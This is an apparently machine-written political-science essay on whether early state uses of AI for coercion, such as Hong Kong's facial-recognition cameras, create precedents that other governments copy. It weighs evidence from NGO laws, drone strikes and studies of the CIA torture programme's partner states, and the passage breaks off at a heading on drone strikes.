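# How early state uses of AI for coercion set precedents other governments copy

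## The claim and the ways a practice can spread between governments

On November 16, 2026, the Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, the city's network of public surveillance cameras. Two days later, they said the network protects national security as well as fighting crime, according to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026). The city's security secretary, Chris Tang, had defended using facial recognition in public cameras in 2024 as "a natural trend" that many other jurisdictions already followed, according to *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition* (Ma, 2024).

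Governments study one another's methods of policing, spying and war, and those methods now include artificial intelligence (AI). A common worry is that the first powerful governments to use AI against people make it easier for others to do the same. Coercion by AI is a state's use of software to decide whom to kill, arrest or punish, or to watch people so closely that they are afraid to act freely. Much of it relies on surveillance AI, which is software that identifies, tracks or profiles people from images, communications or records. A leading state is a government powerful or technically advanced enough that others watch what it does and how it justifies its actions. A precedent is an earlier act, along with the reasons given for it, that others can later cite or learn from.

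Precedents can affect norms as well as practices. A norm is a shared expectation about what governments may properly do, whether or not it is law. Governments seldom reject a norm outright. American officials who defended harsh interrogation after 2001, for example, mostly denied that the methods were torture. Scholars call this norm contestation, which is an open or hidden dispute over whether a norm is valid or applies to a given case. Governments can therefore continue to endorse a norm while the practice it forbids spreads.

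### The chain of premises

The claim that early uses set precedents which others copy combines five premises:

1. A leading state uses a coercive tool and defends its use.
2. Other governments notice.
3. Their conduct changes because of it.
4. The tool makes their repression more effective.
5. The result becomes hard to undo.

Each of these can fail on its own. A leading state may use a tool in secret and leave other governments no justification to copy, or the practice may start somewhere else. Glasius, Schalk and de Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, studied laws that restrict nongovernmental organisations in 96 countries between 1992 and 2016. Bangladesh, Nepal, Bolivia and Belarus were among the early adopters, while Brazil, Russia, India and China adopted such laws late. Influence can also run from a weaker state to a stronger one. According to the University of Bath's *The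 Authoritarian International* (2023), much of the Kremlin's first effort to prevent "colour revolutions", the protest movements that brought down several governments in the region, came from direct talks with Belarus.

The third premise matters most and is the hardest to check, since it compares what happened with what would have happened had the leading state held back. The fourth fails if a police force buys software that it cannot run, or that adds little to informers and beatings. The fifth fails if a later government repeals the law or switches off the cameras. The opposite extreme is lock-in, where a state of affairs stays very hard to reverse for a very long time even if most people come to want it reversed. Governments almost never revoked the NGO restrictions that Glasius and colleagues followed most closely, but 25 years is a short time by the standard of lock-in.

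The claim holds only if all five of its premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have about a one in three chance. Some premises would still matter even if others were false. For example, if AI makes repression more effective and entrenches it, but governments would have adopted AI for this purpose anyway, the harm is just as large, but restraint by a leading state does nothing to reduce it.

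### What research on diffusion measures

Political scientists have studied the third premise for decades, mostly by looking at more benign policies. A practice diffuses when one government's adoption makes another's more likely. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread so quickly in the late twentieth century. Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently, so a researcher who claims diffusion has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict which governments adopt a policy and when.

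A practice can spread between governments through four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Coercion here means pressure by strong states or lenders on weaker ones, not a state's violence against its own people. To demonstrate it, a researcher must name the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy, and find adoption concentrated among countries that depended on it. If competition is at work, a country's choices should follow those of its direct economic rivals. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their main competitors had done so. Learning requires evidence of success abroad before adoption at home. Emulation means copying peers, or following whatever experts currently recommend, without good evidence that the policy works. It should occur mainly among countries that share a language, religion or professional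 networks.

This scheme needs some adapting for repression, because governments could expect credit abroad for liberalising but are usually penalised for repressing. Glasius and colleagues review earlier studies which found that bilateral aid fell after countries passed NGO restrictions. Another state's example matters partly because it may reduce that penalty, an effect the four mechanisms capture only loosely. Competition probably matters little in domestic policing, where states gain nothing by outdoing one another. It matters more with weapons, because a government that fears a rival's arsenal has a reason to buy its own regardless of the rival's legal arguments.

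### Five routes

Permission is the route most people have in mind when they speak of precedent. After a leading state acts, other governments expect a smaller penalty for doing the same, and they change their conduct as a result. Good evidence would be a case in which a government wanted a tool, held back for fear of sanctions, aid cuts or embarrassment, and adopted it once the leading state had acted. The effect should also be largest among governments with the most to lose abroad, because they had the most reason to fear a penalty.

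A government may also cite another's act as an excuse for conduct it would have chosen anyway, and this can sound exactly the same as real influence. China is suspected of doing this when it cited foreign laws to defend its 2015 counterterrorism law. A citation is more likely to be an excuse if the government's plans predate the foreign act, if its conduct goes well beyond the example, or if that conduct continues unchanged after the state it cited has stopped.

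*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012), a review of this literature, repeats a story that shows how hard it is to tell an excuse from permission. In 2009 President Obama put off a meeting with the Dalai Lama until after a trip to China. The Dalai Lama's envoy later complained that some foreign governments used the delay as an excuse: if the United States was shying away, they asked, why should they annoy Beijing? The envoy may have been right. But some of those governments might have received the Dalai Lama had Obama done so first, in which case the delay gave them permission not to. Their words fit both readings. It would be more informative to know whether they had received the Dalai Lama before and whether they did so again once Obama had. An excuse that works can also turn into permission later, because the next government sees the criticism fade and expects milder consequences.

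Learning changes a government's beliefs about what a tool can do, how to run it, and how to write a law around it. The best evidence of learning is copied detail. Gilardi cites a Venezuelan blacklist of tax havens that copied Mexico's so literally that it referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and included Venezuela itself. Governments can also learn badly. One of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce found that governments in rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy and largely ignored evidence that larger public sectors did. A surveillance tool could likewise spread on selective evidence without working very well.

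General ideas, as well as techniques, can spread this way. Asmolov (2026) argues in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates* that Russian narratives about "AI sovereignty" push other countries towards security-driven rules without any export of technology. The paper traces how such narratives may circulate, but establishing diffusion would also require evidence that a government changed its policy after adopting them.

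A practice spreads through supply when governments adopt it because the tools, training or finance for it become available. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites surveillance networks that the Chinese company Huawei helped build in Serbia, Kenya, Pakistan and Laos, and notes that Chinese firms often offer finance together with a ready-made system. If supply drives the spread, adoption should follow contracts, credit and prices, and customers of the same vendor should end up with similar systems whatever they think of its home government. Buyers need not mention a foreign example, so a leading state can spread a practice through its exports even if nobody pays attention to how it polices at home.

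The remaining route is direct cooperation, in which governments train each other's forces, exchange information on opponents or run operations together. Latin America's military regimes, for example, worked closely together to make dissidents disappear (Olar 2019, *Do they know something we don't?*). Evidence of cooperation includes agreements, meetings, and shared files and personnel. Having similar forms of government is poor evidence by itself. Bank and Weyland's *Authoritarian Diffusion and Cooperation* (2019) describes present-day autocrats as driven mainly by pragmatic interests. They will let others subvert a fellow autocrat when it suits them, according to Democratic Audit's *Dictators don't necessarily favour cooperation with other authoritarian regimes over democracies* (2015).

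### Independent adoption

A simpler explanation than any of the five routes is that governments facing similar threats, and able to buy similar tools, may adopt them without influencing one another. Simmons and colleagues discuss an argument of this kind by Frieden and Rogowski, who held that falling transport and communication costs pushed countries to open their economies. Falling prices for cameras and face-matching software could do the same for surveillance, and a map of adoption would look like a wave of imitation. Supply is a separate explanation only where a government would not have adopted the tool without a leading state's own firms, lenders or trainers. If companies in ten countries sell equivalent systems, the government would have found one anyway.

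Researchers can also mistake practices that share a source for independent ones. In 1889 the British statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of marriage customs across societies because some of them might be "duplicate copies of the same original". Researchers still call this Galton's problem. Governments can also react to the same event and copy one another. Glasius and colleagues give the example of airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when every government reacted to the same shock and later adopters also drew on the procedures of earlier ones.

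Researchers still dispute how much these explanations matter, even for democracy, where the data go back decades. In the collection that Simmons and colleagues introduced, Gleditsch and Ward concluded that democracy spreads between neighbours. *Diffusion or Confusion?* (2016) argues instead that economic and political shocks cluster in time and space, and that diffusion plays only a highly conditional part. In *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization*, Houle and Kayser (2019) point to work that found no support for the spread of pro-democracy protest, which many scholars had assumed was how democracy spreads. Confident claims about AI surveillance deserve some suspicion because they rest on far fewer years of data.

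For repression the evidence leans further towards diffusion. The usual statistical approach, as Gilardi describes it, predicts a country's policy from its own circumstances plus a "spatial lag", a weighted average of what other countries did the year before. In simple form:

$$y_{i,t} = \rho \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, y_{j,t-1} + \beta x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the policy of country $i$ in year $t$, and $x_{i,t}$ stands for domestic conditions and outside pressures. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how closely countries $i$ and $j$ are connected, by geography, trade, religion or something else, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. If $\rho$ is clearly above zero after the controls, that is evidence against the null hypothesis that countries choose independently.

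Glasius and colleagues used a version of this method for count data. One additional restriction in the regional average was associated with about twice as many expected restrictions in the country itself. When they defined the neighbourhood as all states within 950 kilometres, the ratio was 1.5. Threats were much weaker predictors. Mass protest in the region had no significant effect, and large strikes aimed at governments had a significant effect only under the 950-kilometre definition. Restrictions were fewer where NGO numbers grew faster, so governments were not simply reacting to a boom in NGOs.

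These results are fairly strong evidence against independent adoption. However, the model controls for differences between years but not for fixed differences between countries, so long-standing similarities within a region could explain part of the association. The model also cannot separate permission from learning. Glasius and colleagues deliberately treat the two together, reasoning that a government that sees its neighbours pass such laws learns both how to do it and that it can get away with it.

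Olar's studies of repression in general are consistent with these findings. The 2019 article found that autocracies adjust their repression to that of regimes with similar institutions, but not to that of regimes with similar experiences of dissent. *Copy thy neighbor* (Olar 2023) covered 138 countries from 1947 to 2007 and found that repression spreads within regions, mainly through trade relations and security alliances. Those channels suggest that repression spreads through close working ties, perhaps including cooperation and supply, more than through the example of a distant great power. None of these studies measured the use of surveillance AI, and the data end in 2016 for Glasius and colleagues and in 2007 for Olar's later article. The studies can show that repressive practices spread between governments, but not that the use of surveillance AI has spread this way.

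### Tests for a particular case

Four kinds of evidence help distinguish the explanations: timing, a comparison group, the government's own statements, and whether the copied feature is specific to the original.

A copied law must come after its source, but adoption dates don't always show which came first. Laws adopted by Yemen in 2001 and Egypt in 2002 set out the same steps for foreign NGOs that wanted to work in the country, in five consecutive articles, down to the 15 days that one ministry had to answer another. Glasius and colleagues treat Egypt as the source because its parliament had first approved its law in 1999, before a court struck it down on procedural grounds. Diffusion can also be slow. A set of restrictions that they traced from Bahrain took almost twenty years to spread through the Gulf, and a study that looked only a year or two ahead would have missed that spread.

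Governments may adopt a practice soon after a leading state does because they are copying it or because all of them are responding to the same event. Comparing groups of governments can help distinguish the two. If governments with close ties to the leading state, or with the most to fear from its disapproval, adopt the practice no faster than similar governments without those ties or fears, the leading state's example probably had little effect. The same is probably true if adoption was already rising at the same rate before the leading state acted. Such comparisons are often hard to find for AI, because the technology reached nearly everyone within a few years.

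A government's stated reasons for adopting a practice are easy to find but can easily be misread. In Hong Kong, the police commissioner at the time, Raymond Siu, called public cameras a "very common measure" overseas and pointed to 7.3 million of them in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*. The Hong Kong Police Force's website lists Britain, Germany, Australia, Singapore and Japan in a passage on "benchmarking". Meanwhile, an initial plan for 2,000 cameras grew into one for about 60,000 by 2028, a figure reported in The Standard's *Police consider facial recognition technology in expanding surveillance network*.

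Most of these comparisons concern cameras, whereas the contested step in 2026 was facial recognition with national security among its purposes. Britain had no settled model for police facial recognition. Its government was still working out its policy when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) appeared, the day after Hong Kong switched on facial recognition. Siu told the press that the city would look at operating procedures elsewhere, according to another South China Morning Post report, which suggests some learning. But none of these statements describes officials who held back for fear of criticism and moved because another government had. Excuse, with perhaps some learning about procedure, seems the better reading. Internal papers or drafts would be better evidence than press conferences, and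 could overturn this reading.

Specific shared details are usually the most convincing evidence that one government copied another. Bahrain's law of 1989 and Oman's of 2000 both forbid associations to take foreign money and require official permission before they send money abroad. Two governments could easily think of those rules separately, but both laws also let associations send books and leaflets abroad without permission, and that shared exception is much harder to attribute to chance. Of the 26 laws from Africa and the Middle East that Glasius and colleagues read, 20 contained provisions closely resembling those of another country. Even so, Oman may not have copied Bahrain, since both could have drawn on an Egyptian or Saudi law. A borrowed clause is also better evidence that a government learned from another's law than that the other's example made it feel free to act, because it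 may have copied the wording for a law it had already decided to pass.

The early American drone strikes involved little AI, since people flew the drones by remote control and decided when to fire. They are still useful for testing how precedents spread between governments, because they have the longest record and are better documented than newer cases. The strikes brought into public view a policy of targeted killing, in which a state plans and carries out the killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody, along with a legal argument for the policy that other governments could adopt or reject.

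The Scholars Strategy Network's *U.S. Drone Tactics and Global Precedents in the Fight Against Terror* makes the usual precedent claim, describing American tactics as "already copied" by other countries. In February 2016, Nigeria fired missiles from its own drone for the first time, at vehicles it took for an ammunition dump of the armed group Boko Haram. The brief also mentions cheap Chinese drones, so supply could be another explanation. And Nigeria struck vehicles on its own territory, while the most disputed American strikes killed people in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Armed drones had clearly spread by 2016, but showing that the American argument for using them across borders had also spread would require evidence of what governments said and did when they killed abroad.

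## Whether American torture after 2001 weakened the ban elsewhere

From 2001 to 2009 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran a secret programme of abduction, detention and torture. The programme began before the drone campaign and involved no AI, but it allows a better test of whether a leading state's violation spreads. The United States broke a clear and almost universally accepted rule. Researchers had scored most countries' abuses for every year since 1981, so there is a record of how governments behaved before and after the violation. Later investigations also named the governments that helped the CIA, so they can be compared with governments that did not.

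President George W. Bush authorised the CIA's detention programme six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It held at least 119 people and moved many of them from country to country. The first, Abu Zubaydah, was a prisoner in six places, including Thailand, Poland and Morocco, before he ended up at Guantánamo Bay in 2006 (Schmidt and Sikkink, *Partners in Crime*, 2018). The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Globalizing Torture* (2013) identified 53 countries, plus Hong Kong, that had assisted the programme. The CIA stopped using its coercive techniques in November 2007, and President Obama formally ended the programme in January 2009.

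### How a norm could unravel

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life cycle of a norm: emergence, cascade and internalisation. First, campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. Once enough governments have adopted it to reach a tipping point, others follow under international pressure, even if nobody at home is demanding it. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

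The life cycle ends with internalisation, but McKeown's *Norm regress* argued that even an internalised norm can break down. McKeown described senior Bush officials as "norm revisionists" who worked against the torture ban much as campaigners work for a new norm. Their tactics, in McKeown's view, resembled those of the movement to ban landmines, except that the officials recast a humanitarian issue as a security issue. McKeown thought that the ban was already in crisis inside the United States and that more torture by liberal states might produce a similar crisis internationally.

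The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, was not convinced by McKeown's argument. Carpenter argued that it relied heavily on the apathy of the American public, and that other governments' reactions would have been a better indicator, but McKeown had little evidence of those.

A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows why the answer is hard to predict from the strength of governments' commitments. Suppose that ten governments would each start to torture once a certain number of others were doing so. Call that number the government's threshold, $\theta_i$. If $n_t$ governments torture in one period, the number in the next is:

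$$n_{t+1} = \#\{\, i : \theta_i \le n_t \,\}$$

If ten governments have thresholds of 0 through 9, the one with threshold 0 starts torturing by itself. That is enough for the government with threshold 1 to follow, those two are enough for the government with threshold 2, and so on until all ten torture. If the second government's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the first government would torture alone because no other government would follow a single violator.

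So the absence of a cascade would not show that governments were firmly committed to the ban, since a little extra reluctance in one government can be enough to stop it. Who goes first also matters. In the second example, if the first violator were so prominent that others counted it as two, the two governments with threshold 2 would follow, and the cascade would again reach all ten. This is what people usually fear when a leading state breaks a ban. But governments can respond only to violations they know about, and for the first few years the CIA's partners knew far more about the programme than anyone else did.

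### What the United States disputed

Scholars distinguish applicatory contestation, a dispute over whether a norm covers a particular case, from validity contestation, a dispute over the norm itself. The Bush administration's lawyers made both kinds of argument in memos written in 2002 and 2003. They disputed how the norm applied by arguing that the Geneva Conventions did not cover the conflict in Afghanistan and by defining torture so narrowly that it excluded the techniques the administration wanted to use. They also argued that the president could override domestic and international law and authorise torture. This challenged the norm itself, because the UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in war or emergency.

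Scholars disagree about whether the United States contested the validity of the torture ban. Birdsall (2016), in *But we don't call it 'torture'!*, held that American practice contested the ban's content and meaning but not its validity. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, call it "covert validity contestation" because the administration publicly affirmed the ban while its secret legal advice and practice denied that it was absolute. The argument about presidential power supports their view. Other governments, however, mostly heard denials. The memos leaked in 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew them that year. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was still telling Europeans that the United States did not condone torture under any circumstances.

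Carpenter pointed out that claiming a norm no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying having done so. The Bush administration mostly denied breaking the ban on torture, so it gave other governments a practice and useful terms such as "enemy combatant" to copy, but only briefly an open argument for torture.

### Four measures of the ban's strength

Schmidt and Sikkink looked for damage to the ban by examining whether governments still accepted it as legitimate, how they reacted to violations, whether they complied, and whether they built institutions to enforce it.

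One sign that the ban kept its legitimacy is that no state withdrew from the UN convention against torture or from the European and inter-American conventions. More than 40 further countries ratified the UN convention after 2000, bringing the total to 162 by 2017. Ten of these new members declared that they did not recognise the competence of the UN's Committee against Torture, compared with five of the more than 120 that had joined earlier. This may mean only that the last countries to join a treaty tend to be the most reluctant. Other governments also became less tolerant of opt-outs and reservations. They had made few formal objections before 2000, but 26 countries objected afterwards, and Qatar withdrew its reservations, perhaps because of the pressure.

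To study reactions, Schmidt and Sikkink started with the 251,287 State Department cables obtained by WikiLeaks and made public in 2010 and 2011. Officials are often franker in private than at the United Nations, so the cables are a good check on public statements. But none of the cables were classified top secret, and coverage varies a lot by country and year.

Many of America's closest allies objected, and some limited their cooperation. Dutch officials raised the treatment of Guantánamo prisoners at every bilateral human rights discussion between August 2002 and August 2003. Worries about handing captives to the Americans delayed a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Denmark later made their own agreements with the Afghan government to keep access to prisoners they had turned over. Finland delayed ratifying an extradition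 treaty, and Britain began requiring advance requests for American intelligence flights through its territory.

In a 2007 debate at the UN General Assembly, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba, which all had poor human rights records, said the United States had no standing to criticise them. None of them said torture was acceptable. Schmidt and Sikkink found no state that applauded torture or said the ban no longer held. Keating (2014), in *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture*, had similarly concluded from governments' public statements that the Bush administration's position did not set off a cascade of support.

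The compliance data come from the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which uses the annual reports of Amnesty International and the State Department to score governments on torture, disappearances, political imprisonment and extrajudicial killing. Each score has three levels: no reported violations, some violations, and frequent or systematic violations. Average torture scores across 202 countries worsened between 1981 and 2011, but mostly before 1990, when the United States was not contesting the ban. The average was roughly flat after 2000.

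Outside monitoring also kept expanding. The number of countries with standing invitations to UN human rights investigators rose from two in 1999 to 32 by 2001 and 94 by 2011. A newer protocol providing for prison inspections had 61 members by 2011.

Taken together, this is good evidence that the ban did not collapse. It is weaker evidence that the American example had no effect, because we can't observe what would have happened if the United States had kept to the ban. Torture might have declined after 2001. Another dataset, which the political scientist Christopher Fariss built to correct for monitors becoming stricter over time, shows respect for human rights improving steadily after the Cold War. The improvement did not reverse after 2001, but a global average can't show whether it would otherwise have been faster. A government that tortures in secret can also join a treaty or issue a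 standing invitation fairly easily.

### What happened to the CIA's partners

Comparing countries gives a better idea of what would have happened otherwise. Of the 53 countries on the Open Society list, 13 only let CIA aircraft stop over. The other 40 helped more actively, by assisting with kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or interrogating prisoners on the CIA's behalf. In *Partners in Crime*, Schmidt and Sikkink compared these 40 with all other countries, using data on 168 independent states from 1992 to 2011.

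Their method, difference-in-differences, asks whether the partners' scores changed more than other countries' scores did over the same years. In simplified form:

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \rho\, y_{i,t-1} + \delta D_{i,t} + \beta x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is country $i$'s human rights score in year $t$, and $D_{i,t}$ switches from 0 to 1 in the year the country first helped the CIA. The term $\alpha_i$ removes fixed differences between countries, and $\gamma_t$ removes anything that affected all countries alike in a given year. The study of NGO laws by Glasius and colleagues could not remove fixed differences between countries. The controls $x_{i,t}$ include internal wars, terrorist attacks, regime type, income, population, and American trade and military aid. The main coefficient, $\delta$, is the change in the score associated with helping the CIA.

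Across all 40 partners, the combined score for the four abuses fell by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 8, where higher scores mean less abuse. The results differ between the 28 non-democratic and 12 democratic partners. The table gives the estimates for each group, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks marking results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Score (higher means less abuse) | Scale | Non-democratic partners | Democratic partners |
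|---|---|---|---|
| All four abuses combined | 0–8 | −0.290 (0.146)* | −0.127 (0.129) |
| Disappearances | 0–2 | −0.144 (0.060)* | +0.038 (0.067) |
| Political imprisonment | 0–2 | −0.119 (0.066) | −0.059 (0.049) |
| Extrajudicial killing | 0–2 | −0.055 (0.067) | −0.059 (0.067) |
| Torture | 0–2 | +0.004 (0.045) | −0.062 (0.043) |

The drop of 0.29 among non-democratic partners is about as large as the drop associated with one additional internal armed conflict in the same model (0.28). For disappearances, the estimate is equivalent to about one in seven of these governments moving down a whole category. Because the model controls for the previous year's score, a lasting effect would add up to more than these estimates.

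Surprisingly, the last row shows no detectable association between helping a torture programme and the torture score. In the 2019 article, a graph of the raw averages seems to show partners torturing more than other countries after 2001, but there is no detectable difference in the fuller model. Schmidt and Sikkink's *Supplementary Materials to "Partners in Crime"* (2018) attribute the overall result to disappearances and political imprisonment. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that non-democratic partners made more people disappear. The common summary, that governments which helped the United States torture went on to torture more themselves, overstates the findings.

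The scoring could be hiding an increase in torture, because a government already in the worst category cannot score lower if it tortures more. Just before the programme began, the future partners averaged 0.67 on torture and 1.60 on disappearances, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 2, so their disappearance scores had much more room to fall. But their average torture score could still fall, so a large and widespread increase in torture should have been visible.

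There is also a case for taking the result at face value. Much of the CIA's work with its partners consisted of seizing people, denying that they were being held, and moving them across borders. Under the proposed mechanism, which Schmidt and Sikkink call "learning by doing", partners would learn those techniques in particular.

The estimates for the 12 democratic partners are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The gap between these partners and the non-democracies is reasonably clear only for disappearances, not for the combined score. The scores also mainly record what governments do to their own citizens, so they would hardly change if a democracy helped torture foreigners in another country's prison. The study *The (de)legitimation of torture* describes how British governments accepted some arguments against torture while contesting others, which let them stay involved in it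 in the 1970s and after 2001.

### Excuse or permission

Individual cases give some idea of how other governments reasoned about the American example, but most are weak evidence that those governments took it as permission to torture.

In 2004 a European Union official told American diplomats that Sudan had borrowed the concept of "illegal combatants" from Guantánamo to justify some of its actions. In 2006 Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, also cited American behaviour when he refused to let UN peacekeepers into Darfur. Sudan was not one of the CIA's 40 partners. Its war in Darfur had started in 2003 for domestic reasons, and there is no sign that the government had been waiting for an American example, so these references to the United States look like an excuse.

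The Comoros, an island state off East Africa, is a clearer case of borrowed language. After a coup attempt in April 2014, the authorities subjected detainees to what they called "enhanced interrogation techniques", the CIA's euphemism. Ministers said the men were enemy combatants without the legal protections of citizens. Two governments are unlikely to come up with both phrases independently, so somebody had presumably learned from the American case. But the coup attempt gave the government its own motive, and the United States had abandoned the programme five years earlier. The account also rests on a single email to one of the article's authors.

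The Gambia is harder to classify because it had helped the CIA. In 2002 it let the agency take away two men, Bisher al-Rawi and Jamil el-Banna. Four years later, after an alleged coup attempt, the government arrested at least 27 people, held them without outside contact and tortured some of them. When an American official complained, the speaker of the national assembly, Belinda Bidwell, brought up Guantánamo and said that "such things even happen in developed countries". She was defending arrests already made, which fits an excuse. But a government that had helped the CIA might also have had good reason to expect only mild American criticism, and that would count as permission.

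The conduct of governments in the Horn of Africa is better evidence of American influence than anything officials said. Kenya, Somalia, Djibouti and Ethiopia began helping the CIA in 2002 and 2003. In the five years to 2001, the State Department and Amnesty International had reported disappearances in only one of them, Ethiopia. In 2007 Kenya sent 85 refugees suspected of terrorist links to Somalia, where they came into Ethiopian custody and were taken to Ethiopia. They had no contact with their families, their embassies or the Red Cross, and many were tortured. The method closely resembled the CIA's and was apparently new for Kenya. Ethiopia was fighting two insurgencies and Somalia's Islamist authorities had just fallen, so the governments had their own reasons to detain people, and the American example is more likely to have influenced how they did it than whether they did.

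### Other explanations for the partner effect

The CIA did not choose its partners at random. If it picked governments that were already abusive or about to become so, their scores might have diverged from other states' without any American influence. Future partners do not appear to have been more abusive beforehand. From 1998 to 2000, they averaged 4.47 on the combined score and other states averaged 4.69, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups were also similar in income, terrorist attacks, trade with the United States and military aid, although future partners had larger populations. Among non-democracies, the two groups followed similar trends before 2001.

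The second possibility is harder to dismiss, because the CIA needed help where it thought al-Qaeda had members, and governments there had growing reasons to crack down on Islamist opponents whether or not they worked with Washington. The controls cover recorded attacks and wars, but not threats that a government feared and kept to itself. In 2011, the last year of the data, the Arab uprisings also hit several partners, including Egypt, Libya, Syria and Yemen. The uprisings can't explain the whole pattern, since the scores had started to diverge years earlier.

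To measure the timing more precisely, Schmidt and Sikkink aligned countries by the year each began to help. The drop in the combined score for non-democratic partners grew from 0.29 to 0.38, as one would expect if participation were the cause. But the finding on political imprisonment became weaker, because the gap came largely from improvements among non-partners, and partners had not become much worse. The result for disappearances is therefore the firmest.

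Better reporting could also make abuse appear to rise. Once journalists and activists knew that a government had worked with the CIA, they may have watched it more closely. To check whether the scores merely reflected the CIA programme, Schmidt and Sikkink searched the annual human rights reports for the names of 136 known CIA prisoners. They found 19, in reports covering 48 combinations of country and year, three quarters of which concerned democracies. Dropping those observations left the results almost unchanged. The timing doesn't fit publicity very well either. A Council of Europe inquiry exposed European governments' involvement in 2007, but the jump in torture scores in 2006 and 2007 came almost entirely from outside Europe, in countries such as Algeria, Jordan and Malaysia. Neither check rules out closer attention to how partners treated their own citizens. If the State Department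 writes gentler reports about countries that cooperate with it, the scores may instead understate abuse there.

If the effect is real, it could have come about in several ways. Partners may have taken American abuses as permission, concluding that Washington would no longer punish what it was doing itself. They may also have learned techniques. The CIA also gave some partners money and removed some of their enemies. For instance, it paid Somali warlords to kidnap suspects and captured members of a group that was trying to overthrow the Libyan government. Techniques, money and direct cooperation could have increased repression even if nobody's view of the ban had changed.

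The effect seems to have outlasted the programme, which counts somewhat against the idea that American complicity mattered only because it protected these governments from criticism. Obama's order of January 2009 should have removed some of that protection, whereas skills and stronger intelligence agencies would persist. However, the data cover only three years after the order, and foreign officials may not have expected harsher consequences, because the Obama administration did not hold anyone accountable for the programme.

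The design can detect only the additional effect of working with the CIA, beyond that of hearing about Guantánamo on the news. The year term, $\gamma_t$, absorbs any influence that the American example had on all countries equally. If that example also made governments outside the programme more abusive, comparing partners with them would understate the effect on partners.

Other scholars draw more optimistic conclusions from the same history. Keating (2016), in *The anti-torture norm and cooperation in the CIA black site programme*, objected to treating the cooperation of so many states, including liberal democracies, as a sign that the ban had badly eroded, because many who did so looked only at the outcome and ignored how the cooperation came about. That is a fair point, since a government that hides a prison and denies that it exists still expects to suffer if people find out. Lesch,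 in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, found that violations can even make a norm clearer. After the UN's Committee against Torture ruled against Israeli and American interrogation methods, it issued a general comment that reaffirmed the absolute ban and spelled it out in more detail. Both arguments concern the standing of the rule, and neither undermines the finding about disappearances, because a norm can become clearer on paper while some governments violate it more.

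### Enforcement, and the thinner rules on AI

Schmidt and Sikkink attribute the uneven results mainly to whether officials expected the ban to be enforced. Officials resisted American requests when they thought helping could land them in court or hurt them politically at home. In 2004, an Irish official warned the Americans about aircraft that stopped at Shannon airport on journeys that also involved moving prisoners. He said government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland itself was violating the torture conventions.

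In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, along with two Italians, for kidnapping a man in Milan who was then tortured in Egypt. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania for their part in the American programme. Most of the penalties fell on the countries that had helped the United States, which itself faced very few.

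The enforcement explanation is plausible but not well tested. The statistical work compares democracies with non-democracies, which differ in many ways besides the strength of their courts. A better test would look at partners such as Azerbaijan and Georgia, which the study counts as non-democratic but which also came under the European Court of Human Rights. If they respected the ban more than similar governments outside the court's jurisdiction, that would suggest enforcement matters. Enforcement may also do more to end a practice than to prevent it, since the threat of court action failed to prevent a good deal of cooperation. Poland, for example, hosted a secret CIA prison in 2002 and 2003, about a decade before the court ruled against it.

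The torture ban had strong legal backing. A treaty defines torture and forbids exceptions, a UN committee monitors compliance, many states make torture a crime at home, and in Europe victims can take governments to an international court. The rules on state use of AI are much less developed. General human rights law and the laws of war apply, but they don't settle how many people the police may put on a facial recognition watchlist, or how long a person must spend checking a target that software has suggested. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't cover military and national security uses, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI lets its members exempt national security.

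The ban on torture held up globally with decades of treaties and court decisions behind it, so its record does not show that norms on AI will survive violations by a leading state. Hardly anyone has agreed on how norms on AI apply, which makes it easy to dispute whether they cover a particular case (applicatory contestation). A government that uses AI coercively will often be able to say, with some justification, that it is breaking no rule.

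Permission may also work differently for AI. It depends on the leading state's conduct lowering the penalty that other governments expect, and that conduct can't lower the penalty much if they already expect little or none for using AI for coercion. Early conduct by leading states could still matter a great deal by preventing a norm from forming, but the torture studies don't measure that effect. It would occur at the start of a norm's life cycle, whereas McKeown described the reversal of an existing norm.

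The partner effect probably carries over to AI more easily, because it does not depend on a mature norm. If it does, influence is likely to be stronger among governments that train together, share intelligence or operate the same systems than among those that only observe. The rules on targeted killing are an intermediate case, because the law on the use of force is old and detailed but governments disagree about how it applies to drone strikes outside a battlefield.

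## Drone strikes and the spread of the American legal argument

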